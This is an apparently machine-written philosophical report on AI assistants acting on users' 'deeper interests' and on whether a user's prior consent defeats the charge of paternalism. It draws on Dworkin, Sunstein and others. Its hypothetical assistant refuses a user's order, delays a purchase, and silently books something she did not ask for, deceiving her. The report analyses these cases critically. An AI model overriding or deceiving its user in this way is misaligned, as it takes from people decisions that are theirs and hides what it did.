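# Delegating Judgment to an AI Assistant: Does the User's Consent Answer the Charge of Paternalism?

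## What an assistant does when it acts on your deeper interests, and why that is called paternalism

AI assistants are programs that carry out tasks for a person who asks in ordinary language. Early ones answered questions and drafted text. Current ones also act through the person's own email, calendar and payment accounts, so they need some standard of what counts as helping. An assistant can do what the user says, or it can estimate what the user would want if better informed and more reflective, and act on that estimate even where it departs from the request. In this report, the user's "deeper interests" are what the assistant estimates the user would want under those conditions. The assistant can't confirm the estimate, because it has no access to a better-informed, more reflective version of the user.

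Critics call this way of helping paternalism because it treats an adult as a parent treats a child. Defenders reply that the assistant imposes nothing, because the user agreed to the help beforehand by switching on a setting or giving a general instruction. That reply depends on several separate claims about what paternalism is and what the user agreed to.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through any accounts the user has connected. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot may notice, without being asked, that an internet bill has jumped and look for a better deal, or that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves.

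### What an assistant might follow

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished several things that an AI system might follow. If the assistant follows instructions, it books the cheapest seat on sale, even if that means a night on an airport floor. If it follows intentions, it works out that the traveller meant the cheapest tolerable flight. Revealed preferences, the wants shown by past behaviour, might point to a direct flight, because the traveller has always paid extra for one. Informed preferences are what the traveller would want the assistant to do if rational and informed, knowing for instance that a strike will close the connecting airport. The traveller's interest, objectively speaking, might be to stay at home and rest. Gabriel's list ends with moral values,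 which matter most when other people are affected.

Deeper interests are a kind of informed preference, and they raise the difficulties Gabriel identifies with such preferences. An assistant can't infer them from behaviour alone, because many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour sensible, and people also choose things out of ignorance or addiction. To get from observed preferences to informed ones, a system has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens or filter", and somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Full information and clear reasoning also don't guarantee prudence. A person can know everything about smoking, think it over carefully, and still want to smoke. An assistant acting on that person's deeper interests would buy the cigarettes, even at the expense of the person's health.

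Developers already ask their models to do some of this. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic tells Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and the user's long-term flourishing. When asked to fix one bug, Claude should point out others it notices but need not fix them. If it disagrees with the way a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns and should then try to do it the user's way. Anthropic also warns against making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is ambiguous. The deeper goal therefore affects what Claude mentions and how it interprets an unclear request, but the user still decides matters within their own life.

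### How a system makes the estimate

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of the estimate. It describes a Stanford research system designed to infer why people do what they do on their computers, and an agent called Dawn that acts on those inferences.

The system records the user's screen over at least four days, taking screenshots when the user types or clicks. Software on the user's machine discards images that contain keywords for sensitive matters such as finance or healthcare. An image-reading model then transcribes the rest and summarises what the user was doing. A language model uses this material to write short descriptions of the user's behaviour, called observations. In the paper's worked example, which uses chat logs instead of screenshots, a user called Amy asks ChatGPT to make her draft more theoretical, then rejects the result as too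 pretentious.

Next, a language model interprets the observations by grouping those that recur or conflict and proposing a motive for each group. In Amy's case, it inferred that she wants AI to speed up her writing but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. One observation can support many such "insights", which is why the researchers call the structure a lattice. The model then applies the same procedure to the insights from each day to separate recurring motives from those specific to one setting.

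Dawn uses the results to decide what help to offer. It infers the user's current tasks from the last day's screenshots and keeps only those where knowing this particular user would change the response a good deal (a model scores each task from 0 to 1, and the cut-off is 0.75). For each task, it picks the two most relevant insights and proposes actions, which an agent with access to the user's files, documents and calendar can carry out. One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. A comparison agent, which knew only the context of the task, proposed an outline with sources. Dawn had inferred that she switched between platforms when the work felt uncertain, so it proposed, without being asked, to break the report into small pieces with scheduled breaks.

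Zhao and colleagues had nine participants rate statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3, for a total of 174 ratings. Half the statements came from latticing and half from an existing method that stays closer to the observed facts. The latticed statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the other method. For accuracy, the latticed statements averaged 1.30 and the others 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on the main test (p = 0.08) but was on a back-up test (p = 0.04), so the deeper insights are probably somewhat less accurate.

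A different group of twelve people rated 140 proposed actions across 35 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 for addressing underlying needs and the comparison agent's averaged 3.84, while the two tied at 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Participants gave 40% of Dawn's proposals a 6 or 7 for addressing their needs, and 14% a 1 or 2. These results are good, but they support only a modest claim, because all twelve participants were students and they were judging suggestions. Dawn did not refuse or replace anything a participant had asked for, so the ratings do not show how people would react if it did.

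The system's insights about one participant were skewed because it had watched her only during spring break. Another participant read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem, but on reflection he agreed about the tension and disagreed that it was bad for him. The system had described his behaviour roughly correctly, but it had ranked research above friends, which he did not.

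Zhao and colleagues themselves write that a system has to balance acting on insights against being paternalistic, and that the authoritative phrasing of AI output tends to hide the subjective judgments in it. Their remedy for paternalism is collaboration, in which the user stays involved by editing what the agent proposes or by supplying a first idea that is then refined using the insights. They also stress explicit consent, but in discussing surveillance and persuasion.

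### Dworkin's three conditions

The best-known definition of paternalism comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

- the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the first party does this without the other person's consent;
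- the first party does it only because of a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or in some way promote that person's interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to define. Physical compulsion clearly meets it, and so do lying, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing conditions. A harder case is a father who doubts that one child can manage money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away.

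The consent condition covers actions the user does not know about as well as those the user objects to, because a person who does not know what is happening has not agreed to it. The condition about motive narrows the definition. An assistant that blocks a purchase to protect its maker from a lawsuit, or to steer the user towards a partner's shop, may be doing something wrong, but it is not being paternalistic.

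Soft paternalists think such interference is justified only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

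Weak paternalism overrides a person's choice of means, while strong paternalism also overrides their ends. A weak paternalist would force a seatbelt on someone who already prefers safety to convenience, because going without one defeats that person's own aim. A strong paternalist would also force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in her hair to safety, because the paternalist thinks her preference is mistaken. The student who cooked with his friends shows how easily an assistant could slide from weak to strong paternalism. An agent that cleared his evenings for research would judge that it was helping him towards his goals, when it was in fact correcting them.

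### Dana's assistant

Dana, an invented user who will serve as the test case, switches on a setting that lets her assistant "act on what I would really want". This is a standing delegation, a permission given once for another party to decide on her behalf until she withdraws it. The permissions that OpenAI describes for its own products are narrower. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option, which lets an app carry out supported actions in future without asking each time, but is not available for actions that need additional safety review. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that purchases through the Wallet feature still need the user's approval. Unlike these settings, which apply to particular kinds of action, Dana's gives only a standard, so the assistant has to work out which actions meet it.

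Over the following weeks the assistant does four things:

- (a) It picks a dental plan for her, a matter she had never thought about.
- (b) It holds an impulsive purchase for a day before letting it through.
- (c) It openly refuses to place an order.
- (d) It silently books something other than what she asked for.

The dental plan is a case of gap-filling, because the assistant decides a matter on which Dana has expressed no wish. The other three cases are overrides, in which the assistant acts against, delays or replaces what she now asks for. In all four cases, the assistant is assumed to act only for her good, so the condition about motive is met.

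Without the setting, some of the four acts would meet the interference condition more clearly than others. The dental plan resembles the father's bequest. The assistant has made a choice that was Dana's to make, but it has not blocked anything she was trying to do, and the interference looks slight if she can easily change the plan. The held purchase is a clearer case because the assistant has imposed a waiting period. A soft paternalist would also find it the easiest of the four to accept, provided that the day is used to find out whether Dana means to buy the item and the purchase then goes through if she does.

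People will disagree about whether refusing Dana's order is paternalistic. She knows about the refusal and can place the order herself, so the assistant has arguably just declined to help. That argument is less convincing if the assistant holds her passwords and she has come to do all her shopping through it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational agents, or the companies behind them, as fiduciaries, meaning parties with a duty to serve someone else's best interests. It anticipates a similar case, the complaint that such an agent would turn down a request for tips on the best vape, and answers that a fiduciary advises and does not act as a moral authority. On that view, the assistant should tell Dana what it thinks of the order, but it is much less clear that it should refuse to place it.

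The silent booking interferes in a different way, by deception. Dworkin describes a husband who swaps his sleeping pills for cough medicine so that his wife cannot harm herself with them. He tells no lie, but she now has a false belief about what is in the bottle. Dana likewise believes she has the booking she asked for, so she cannot object or go elsewhere.

### The consent reply

But Dana did switch the setting on, and on Dworkin's definition that should matter a great deal to the assistant's defense.

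1. An act is paternalistic only if it lacks the consent of the person it is meant to benefit.
2. Dana consented, by switching on the setting.
3. Her consent covers this act.
4. So this act is not paternalistic.

The argument is valid and appealing. Dworkin himself says that any sensible view must distinguish good done to people with their consent from good done to them against their will. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further, holding that people may choose not to choose and that forcing a decision on them can itself be paternalistic. But both philosophers and users have grounds to dispute each of the three premises.

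Premise 1 follows from Dworkin's conditions, but not everyone accepts them. On rival definitions, something other than missing consent makes an act paternalistic. The conclusion may also fall short of what a defender of the assistant wants, because an act that isn't paternalistic can still be wrong, and the silent booking would still be a deception.

Premise 2 treats a tap on a settings screen as consent, but whether it is depends on what Dana understood at the time. The overrides, unlike the dental plan, also raise a problem of timing. When the assistant holds, refuses or replaces something Dana requests, her present request conflicts with her earlier agreement. If the request withdraws that agreement, at least for that one purchase or booking, she no longer consents.

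Premise 3 is about the scope of the user's permission. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 participants who handed tasks to a general-purpose AI agent. In the email task, all 20 identified the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest aspect, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret" and attribute it to a mismatch between what the agent did and what the user had authorised. Participants had given the agent the job but did not think they had permitted everything it turned out to involve. The study is small, and people's surprise does not settle what they had agreed to, but it does show that a competent result does not prove the user had authorised everything the agent did.

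Dana's wording makes the scope of her consent even harder to judge. She may have agreed to whatever she would in fact want on reflection. If so, her consent doesn't cover any act based on a wrong estimate of what she would want, and neither she nor the assistant can tell in advance which acts those are. Or she may have agreed to whatever the assistant *judges* that she would want, in which case her consent covers all four acts, including any mistakes, and she has let the assistant decide how much authority it has.

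## Sunstein's argument that people may choose not to choose

Sunstein, who co-wrote the book *Nudge*, makes the fullest case for honouring a delegation like Dana's. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) argued that making people choose when they would rather not can itself be paternalistic. Opponents of paternalism often regard default rules, under which people get a certain option unless they ask for another, as paternalistic, and "active choosing", in which people have to say what they want, as the remedy.

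### Why a choice not to choose deserves respect

Some people want others to choose for them, and will pay for it. Sunstein (2017) listed their reasons in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, a short restatement of the argument. They may lack expertise, be too busy, or find the subject painful, as with organ donation or end-of-life care. They may not want the responsibility, or the regret if things go badly, and some find it a relief or even fun to let someone else choose. In *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?*, Sunstein (2015) also mentioned patients under stress and people who know they are prone to biases such as unrealistic optimism.

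A person who tells an adviser to fill in her pension form is choosing not to choose. She has decided who will make the decision, unlike someone who fails to choose by repeatedly putting the form off. Sunstein also counts people who have said nothing but would hand the choice over if asked. Including them relies on hypothetical consent, which is agreement a person would give but has not given. Dana's defender does not need hypothetical consent, because Dana did switch her setting on.

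People who oppose paternalism usually appeal to welfare or to autonomy, and Sunstein uses both appeals to defend choosing not to choose. The welfare appeal goes back to Mill, who held that ordinary people know far more about their own circumstances than any outsider can. Jones, for example, expects to choose badly among retirement plans and would rather have a specialist set the default. Smith is very busy and has more important things to think about than health insurance. If Jones and Smith know best what is good for them, they also know best when to hand a choice over. An outsider who makes them choose anyway puts a general opinion about the value of choosing ahead of their knowledge of their own lives.

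However, Jones may know that he is bad at pensions without knowing whether the specialist is any good. Mill's point is about what people know of themselves, but sensible delegation also depends on knowing the delegate, and a regulator or someone who has tested the product may know more about it than the user does. So the welfare argument supports Dana's wish to be rid of certain decisions better than it supports her choice of this assistant to make them.

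The appeal to autonomy holds that people are entitled to run their own lives even if they do it badly, and that taking a decision away from them insults their dignity. Sunstein's example is Harper (called Winston in the 2017 version), who lets someone else handle matters such as health insurance, energy suppliers and credit cards. Refusing to allow this would not respect Harper's dignity. Everyone faces more decisions than they can attend to, and choosing the few that deserve attention is part of running one's own life.

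Sunstein calls it "choice-requiring paternalism" when an institution makes Jones or Harper choose because it thinks choosing is good for them. Under his working definition, an institution is paternalistic when it doubts that people's choices will serve their welfare and takes steps to change those choices for their own good. Unlike Dworkin's definition, this one has no consent condition, but motive matters just as much. A company is being paternalistic if it makes users confirm every purchase because it thinks people ought to practise making decisions, and the users would rather not.

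A choice not to choose can be a mistake. Someone whose last decision went wrong may overreact and delegate too many later ones. Someone else may give too much weight to the effort of learning about pensions now and too little to thirty years of better returns, leaving themselves worse off later. Sunstein accepts that such mistakes could sometimes justify making people choose. But he replies that opponents of paternalism normally respond to mistakes by giving people better information, and that they should do the same here. He also sees no general reason to think that people get this choice wrong more often than others. People tend to be overconfident and to underestimate how much time choosing takes, so they may well delegate too little.

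That reply works for pension specialists, but it is weaker for an AI assistant, because people can be overconfident about a tool as well as about themselves.

### Asking whether someone wants to choose

Institutions can require choices with different degrees of force. Australia penalises people who do not vote. An employer can stop people from starting work until they fill in a health insurance form, and a state could refuse a driving licence to anyone who has not decided about organ donation. Shops require choosing in a weak sense, because customers get nothing unless they pick something. Sunstein points out that sellers could remove even this requirement by predicting what people want and sending it to them. He has surveyed the public about this arrangement.

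Sunstein's preferred compromise is "simplified active choosing", in which an institution asks people whether they want to choose and gives the default to anyone who does not. A doctor might ask a cancer patient whether she would like to go through the possible treatments herself or rely on the standard one. The patient can hand over the decision by answering the question, whereas under a plain default she would get the standard treatment if she said nothing.

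Sunstein concedes, however, that people who want to avoid choosing may dislike the choice about whether to choose as much as any other, and that the charge of paternalism therefore still applies to simplified active choosing, though with less force. With an assistant, the problem grows with the number of tasks. It is considerate to ask "Would you like to pick the dental plan, or shall I?" once, but asking something like it forty times a week would bring back most of the burden the assistant was supposed to remove. A standing delegation avoids this by asking only once, but Dana then has to answer before she knows what her answer will cover.

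### Delegation among other ways of deciding

Delegation is only one way to avoid a tedious or difficult decision. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999) distinguished decisions about the matter itself, such as which flight to book, from second-order decisions about how to decide. A person can adopt a rule, a presumption or a looser standard, take small steps, pick more or less at random, or delegate.

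These strategies differ in when they require effort and from whom. A rule against drinking alcohol before dinner, an example from Sunstein's 2023 chapter of the same name, takes some effort to settle on and very little thought afterwards. Picking takes little effort at any stage. Delegation takes little effort from the person who delegates because somebody else does the work.

The 2023 chapter contrasts delegation with rebuttable presumptions, and fixed rules with small, reversible steps. Dana's setting, "act on what I would really want," could mean more than one of these. She may have meant that the assistant's choices should stand unless she objects, which is a rebuttable presumption that an explicit order from her rebuts. She may have meant that the assistant should try things she can easily undo. The assistant has a claim to keep deciding after she has said what she wants only if she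 handed the decisions over outright.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, apply the 1999 scheme to AI and count even acting on a system's recommendation as delegating. This is a broad use of the word, since a person who reads a recommendation and follows it still makes the final decision. Dana often doesn't make the final decision when her setting is on.

### Decision costs and error costs

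Sunstein holds that whether to choose or to delegate depends largely on two costs. Decision costs are the time, effort and worry that go into deciding. Error costs are what people lose when the decision turns out wrong, weighted by how likely that is. In symbols, each way of deciding has

total cost = *D* + (*p* × *L*)

where *D* is the decision cost, *p* the chance of a mistake and *L* the loss if the mistake happens. If several different mistakes are possible, one adds up *p* × *L* for all of them. The best way of deciding is the one with the lowest total.

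Suppose Dana needs a health insurance plan for next year. (The figures are invented.) Choosing one herself would take six hours, which she values at $30 each, and she would pay another $40 to be spared the worry, so *D* is $220. She has a 35% chance of picking a plan that leaves her $600 worse off than the best one. If she delegates, she spends half an hour describing her health and budget, which costs $15. The assistant has only a 25% chance of going wrong, but its mistakes cost her $800 because they tend to involve things it didn't know about her.

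| | Decision cost | Chance of a mistake | Loss | Expected error cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana chooses | $220 | 35% | $600 | $210 | $430 |
| The assistant chooses | $15 | 25% | $800 | $200 | $215 |

Delegating is better by $215, and almost all of the difference comes from decision costs, since the assistant's expected error cost is only slightly lower than Dana's. Delegating would remain the better option until the assistant's error rate reached about 52%. This is why delegation appeals to busy people even when the delegate is mediocre. An AI assistant adds to the appeal by doing in minutes what a human adviser would bill for by the hour.

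The formula works only when somebody can list and value the possible outcomes. Benk and Sokol call problems that meet this condition "small-world" and contrast them with "large-world" problems, where people do not know all the possible outcomes or even which goals matter. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but distance is the wrong criterion, because the left path has no trees for shelter. The hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head.

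Choosing an insurance plan is fairly close to a small-world problem, but working out what Dana would really want is not. Nobody can estimate *p* before deciding what counts as a mistake, and under her setting the assistant makes much of that decision.

### The limits Sunstein accepts

People learn by choosing, and Sunstein thinks that requiring a choice may be right where it is important for them to learn and to develop their own preferences. In the insurance example, suppose that after one laborious year Dana understands insurance, so that in each later year choosing costs her $60 and her chance of a mistake falls to 10%. Over five years, choosing for herself costs $430 for the first year plus $120 for each of the next four, or $910. Delegating costs $15 once and $200 a year, or $1,015, so it is more expensive over five years even though it was cheaper in the first. But the assistant may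 learn as well. If its error rate falls to 20% from the second year on, delegating costs $855 and is again the cheaper option. Which option is cheaper therefore depends largely on whether Dana or the assistant learns faster, and the assistant has an advantage if it gets all the practice.

Tastes also change. An assistant that works from Dana's record will keep serving her old tastes, and if it makes all her choices, she has fewer chances to discover new ones.

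The delegate may also serve its own interests. Sunstein writes of people delegating to institutions they *trust*, but that trust can be misplaced. If the insurance assistant earns commissions and steers Dana to a bad plan 60% of the time, the total cost of delegating under the formula rises to $495. She should then choose a plan herself, but she might never find out that the assistant was steering her.

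Finally, some decisions may not be a person's to give away. Sunstein makes an exception to the autonomy argument when choosing not to choose amounts to giving up one's freedom. The extreme case is selling oneself into slavery, which Mill also ruled out. Sunstein is also wary of handing over one's vote, religion or choice of spouse. Dana's setting excludes none of these. Read literally, it would allow an assistant with access to her email to break off an engagement because it estimated that she would want to on reflection.

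### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) later applied these ideas to AI in *Brave New World?*. He described "choice engines", which take some information about a person and return a recommendation or a short list. In one trial, he told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and found that its list of eight breeds matched his tastes almost perfectly.

He wants such engines because interventions that treat everyone alike often affect the wrong people. Graphic warning labels on sugary drinks, for example, affect people without self-control problems more than people with them, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see the labels. An engine with information about each user could leave alone those who don't need help.

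Choice engines mostly advise rather than decide. In the examples about dogs, laptops and cars, the engine recommends and the person buys. But Sunstein also proposes that employers enrol each employee by default in the retirement plan most likely to improve that employee's well-being, given everything relevant the employer knows, and let the employee opt out. He also describes several degrees of paternalism. An engine that only offers a menu need not be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of certain options, such as warnings, extra clicks and "are you sure you want to?" queries. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan except the one it rates best, or makes the others extremely hard to get.

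Sunstein calls for a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things, but in the 2024 paper that freedom is "only a presumption". Evidence that people are seriously harming their future selves could overcome it. His main example is fuel economy. One study he cites found that car buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price, which suggests that they neglect the future. Other studies he reports point the opposite way, including one in which buyers who received better information about fuel costs kept choosing the same cars. Those buyers may have been short-sighted, or they may just have liked the cars. An engine would have to determine which before it could "correct" them, and it could not do so from their purchases alone.

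Sunstein even suggests that AI might determine how much choosing people do. Consumers could pick between a "Keep It Simple" engine and a "Tell Me Everything" engine, or the system could assign one based on its prediction of what they would choose if informed and free of bias. In the second arrangement, the system's estimate of users' deeper interests determines how much it asks or tells them, whereas Jones and Harper made that choice themselves.

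In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) presents choice engines as compatible with the liberalism of Mill and Friedrich Hayek, the economist who stressed that much knowledge is scattered among individuals. He again calls for a high degree of freedom of choice, and says that engines can respect it partly by adapting to each person. He also warns that engines may deceive or manipulate people, and wants legal safeguards to prevent this.

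### Whether opting out stays meaningful

The philosopher Philipp Koralus doubts that keeping all the options open is enough. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), he distinguishes agency, the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, which he understands as self-rule or ownership of one's judgments. Modern life involves so many complicated decisions that someone who refuses all help from AI may lose agency, but a person who accepts it everywhere may lose autonomy and end up living by what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

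One of his objections is about accountability. When each person gets a different nudge, nobody can easily see what the system is doing to people in general, so it is harder to argue about in public than a warning label that everybody sees. Another is about learning. Every recommendation depends on a model of how the world works, and people who see their options only after the model has sorted them have less chance to find out where it is wrong. People also discover what they value partly by making decisions, so a system that helps with nearly all their decisions may come to shape the standards they use to judge it and to decide whether to keep using it.

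Koralus also asks whose interests the engine serves. A health agency may want to show soda drinkers a gruesome warning, but few people would buy an assistant that showed them one. He concludes that personalised AI versions of many existing nudges make sense only if the AI is largely centrally controlled. This objection is weaker against Dana's assistant, since she turned it on and wants its help. It still applies to some extent, because the company that built the assistant influences what it treats as a bias.

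*Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord's Cosmos Institute essay replying to "Liberal AI", goes further, arguing that Sunstein takes only half of what Mill offers. Mill said that people should be left alone partly because they know their own circumstances best, and an AI with enough data might weaken that reason. But Mill also thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows with use. A woman who lets an engine pick her car may well get a better car. If she lets engines make every significant choice for ten years, she can still opt out at any time, but she may no longer have the judgment to know when she should. And the better the engine does, the more sensible it is to defer to it, which weakens her judgment further.

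McCord's other main argument is that the engine steers people towards what they would choose if informed and unbiased, but also determines what counts as a bias. A person who follows its advice for years may come to want what it recommends, and she will feel she is getting closer to what she wanted all along.

There is little evidence for the decline so far. The Cosmos Institute essay cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT did 48% better on practice assignments but 17% worse on an exam without it, and another in which experienced programmers using AI tools worked 19% more slowly while believing they were faster. The first study is evidence that help can get in the way of learning. The second is more relevant to whether people can tell how much a tool is helping them. Both looked at learning or doing a task, and neither followed people who had delegated their everyday choices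 for years.

Sunstein has some answers. He already accepts learning as a reason to choose for oneself, and in the insurance example it was enough to reverse the result. He can also say that attention is limited, so a person who doesn't spend six hours on insurance can use her judgment on something that matters more to her. Koralus concedes something close to this when he says that defaults do not undermine autonomy just by being defaults. Finally, making people choose in order to maintain their judgment would be choice-requiring paternalism, and a critic would have to defend it as such. This last answer doesn't apply to Koralus, because he wants assistants that ask good questions and help people inquire for themselves, and anyone who preferred a choice engine could still use one.

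McCord's point about the standard is harder to answer, because the cost test only works if someone can tell what counts as an error. Sunstein says the chooser's interests should be understood as the chooser would define them, which is right in principle. But if the engine has spent years shaping how Dana defines her interests, its measured error rate will fall whether or not it serves her any better. Someone would need to check its choices against a standard it had not helped to form, and the formula doesn't include the cost of doing that.

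### From honouring Dana's delegation to overriding her

Sunstein's argument largely supports Dana's defender on the dental plan. Dana had no view about dental plans and preferred not to form one. If the company had made her study the options for her own good, it would have been the one acting paternalistically. She should still be able to change the plan, which requires the assistant to tell her what it picked. Giving her that chance takes little effort. In the insurance example, if she spent twenty minutes, worth $10, reviewing the assistant's choice and caught half of its mistakes, the total cost of delegating would fall from $215 to $125.

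Her other three cases are different because she has asked for something. On Sunstein's scale, holding her purchase for a day is moderately paternalistic, and refusing her order is highly paternalistic if she can't easily place it elsewhere. The silent booking is the sort of deception he wants the law to prevent.

The reasons for respecting a choice not to choose don't apply in these cases. Dana delegated decisions to save herself the trouble of making them, but by the time she says which insurance plan she wants, she has already spent the six hours. The assistant's advantage is now only the difference in error costs, $210 for her choice against $200 for its own, so it has shrunk from $215 to about $10. It rises to a few tens of dollars if we account for the fact that at least one of them must be wrong when they disagree. We have to weigh that small gain against her annoyance at being overruled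 and the time she will spend undoing the assistant's decision.

The welfare argument doesn't give the earlier choice priority either. If Dana knows best, that was presumably true when she switched on the setting and is still true now, and her later choice has the advantage of being about this particular purchase. The autonomy argument held that Harper's dignity required others to respect a decision to let someone else choose. It is hard to see how the same respect could require them to ignore Harper on a day when Harper wants to choose.

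Some people delegate because they know they are biased, and that reason does support holding the purchase. Dana may have switched on the setting because she buys things on impulse and regrets it. If so, letting an impulsive purchase through would defeat the purpose of her delegation. The gap in error costs could also be large for her. But holding the purchase on those grounds assumes that Dana's earlier judgment has authority over her later one, and the argument for choosing not to choose shows only that she was entitled to delegate.

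Sunstein does make a different argument that would cover this case, which is that serious harm to a person's future self can overcome the presumption in favour of free choice. He uses it to discuss laws such as fuel economy standards, and it would work just as well if Dana had never touched the setting. A defender who relies on it is arguing that paternalism towards Dana is justified whether or not she consented.

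## Whether consent stops an act from being paternalistic

The first premise of the consent reply is that an act is paternalistic only if the person it is meant to benefit hasn't agreed to it. This is true on some definitions of paternalism and false on others. To test this premise alone, suppose Dana understood her setting when she switched it on, and its wording covered everything the assistant then did.

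### Definitions with a consent condition

Dworkin's definition makes the premise true automatically, since acting without consent is one of his three conditions. He did not include that condition in his first essay on the subject, from 1972, where he defined paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Under that definition, holding Dana's purchase is paternalistic even if she agreed to the hold, though her agreement might help to justify it. Dworkin now advises choosing a definition for its usefulness, and allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that one might suit doctors and patients while another suits laws on unhealthy food. A defender of the assistant therefore needs a reason to prefer a definition with a consent condition.

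Husak concludes in *Paternalism and Consent* that consent takes a case out of the category of paternalism altogether. He reasons from the case of Billy, a four-year-old who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream. Billy's father withholds the ice cream until the vegetables are gone, and Billy protests loudly. Husak considers this justified paternalism. But suppose that Billy, a precocious child, comes to see the point of a balanced diet and decides to eat his vegetables first. His father has then persuaded him and has no need to interfere.

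Billy agrees at the time, but the three overrides in Dana's case go against what she is asking for at the time. Husak holds that interfering with someone for their own good is still genuine paternalism if they consented beforehand but refuse when the moment comes, as when a gambler asks casinos to bar him and later wants to get in. His view therefore supports the consent reply for the dental plan, which Dana doesn't object to, but not for the three overrides.

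Husak also gives consent a smaller part in justifying paternalism than most people would expect. Whether the father acts reasonably depends on how slight the interference is, how valuable its aim is, how likely it is to work, how badly placed Billy is to decide, and whether the father stands in the right relationship to him. Consent is not on the list, although Husak worries that earlier consent might create the relationship. A one-day hold on a purchase is a slight interference, but Dana is a competent adult and the assistant is not her parent, so her setting may be all that gives it standing to interfere.

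Husak also doubts that an arrangement people can easily reverse interferes with them at all. American regulators require a three-day cooling-off period for door-to-door sales, and he sees this as helping buyers to satisfy their own preferences. Dana's assistant restricts her more than the federal rule restricts buyers, because it stops the sale and makes her wait, whereas the rule lets the sale go ahead and allows the buyer to cancel. The complaint against the assistant would be much weaker if she could release the purchase with one tap.

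### Whether a request removes the insult

Other philosophers think the trouble with paternalism lies in one person's judgment taking the place of another's. Seana Shiffrin gave an influential version of this view in 2000. As Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, reports it, A behaves paternalistically towards B when A's act or omission

- aims to affect B or B's sphere of legitimate agency;
- substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's;
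- concerns B's own interests, or matters legitimately within B's control;
- rests on A's view that A's judgment or agency is in some respect better than B's on those matters.

Shiffrin's definition does not mention consent, nor does it require A to restrict B's liberty or aim at B's welfare. But consent can affect whether A has substituted its judgment for B's. Cholbi (2016) defends a similar view in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, arguing that a person who consents supplies the judgment behind the act herself. The other party may still believe that its judgment is better. If Dana asks the assistant to pick her dental plan because it knows more about dental plans, its confidence on the subject is not an insult to her.

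This explanation depends on Cholbi's claim that paternalism insults people *because* it intrudes on their agency. If paternalism were instead wrong mainly for the low opinion it expresses, consent might leave some of the wrong in place. Cholbi seems to be right that the intrusion comes first. If an accountant treats a client like an idiot while doing exactly what he hired her to do, he may reasonably resent her manners, but he can't complain that she took over his accounts.

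Groll makes a similar point about the word "substitute". When a hockey coach sends on Mats Naslund for Bob Gainey, Naslund takes nothing that belonged to Gainey. But saying that one person has substituted her judgment for another's suggests that the decision properly belonged to the other person. Authorisation can therefore remove the substitution by making the decision one the assistant may take. Authorisation does this for the dental plan, but it does so for the overrides only if the decision still belongs to the assistant after Dana has asked for something specific. Shiffrin's definition can't settle whether it does without a separate account of who controls what.

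If Dana's request does take the decision back, the assistant acts paternalistically even if it openly refuses the order. Groll describes a man, Rob, who hides his own car keys so that his friend Fatima can't drive to a concert that might ruin her hearing. Fatima has no claim to the keys, yet many people would call what Rob does paternalistic. So the fact that an assistant may decline to help doesn't by itself answer the charge of paternalism.

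Groll explains the wrong in this case by arguing that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Anyone else needs their authorisation. Groll thinks birthday presents and surprise parties are compatible with this right because people who give them normally assume, correctly, that they have implicit permission. Romantic partners grant each other a broader "open-textured permission", as he calls it, to look after each other. Such permissions have limits. A woman may be delighted when her husband books a restaurant without asking, but furious when he cancels her job interview because he thinks she needs a rest.

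Dana's setting resembles the permission partners give each other, and on Groll's view it could authorise a good deal. But the assistant starts with only a single sentence on a settings screen, whereas couples learn the limits of their permission over years of seeing what pleases and annoys each other.

### Treating a person's will as decisive

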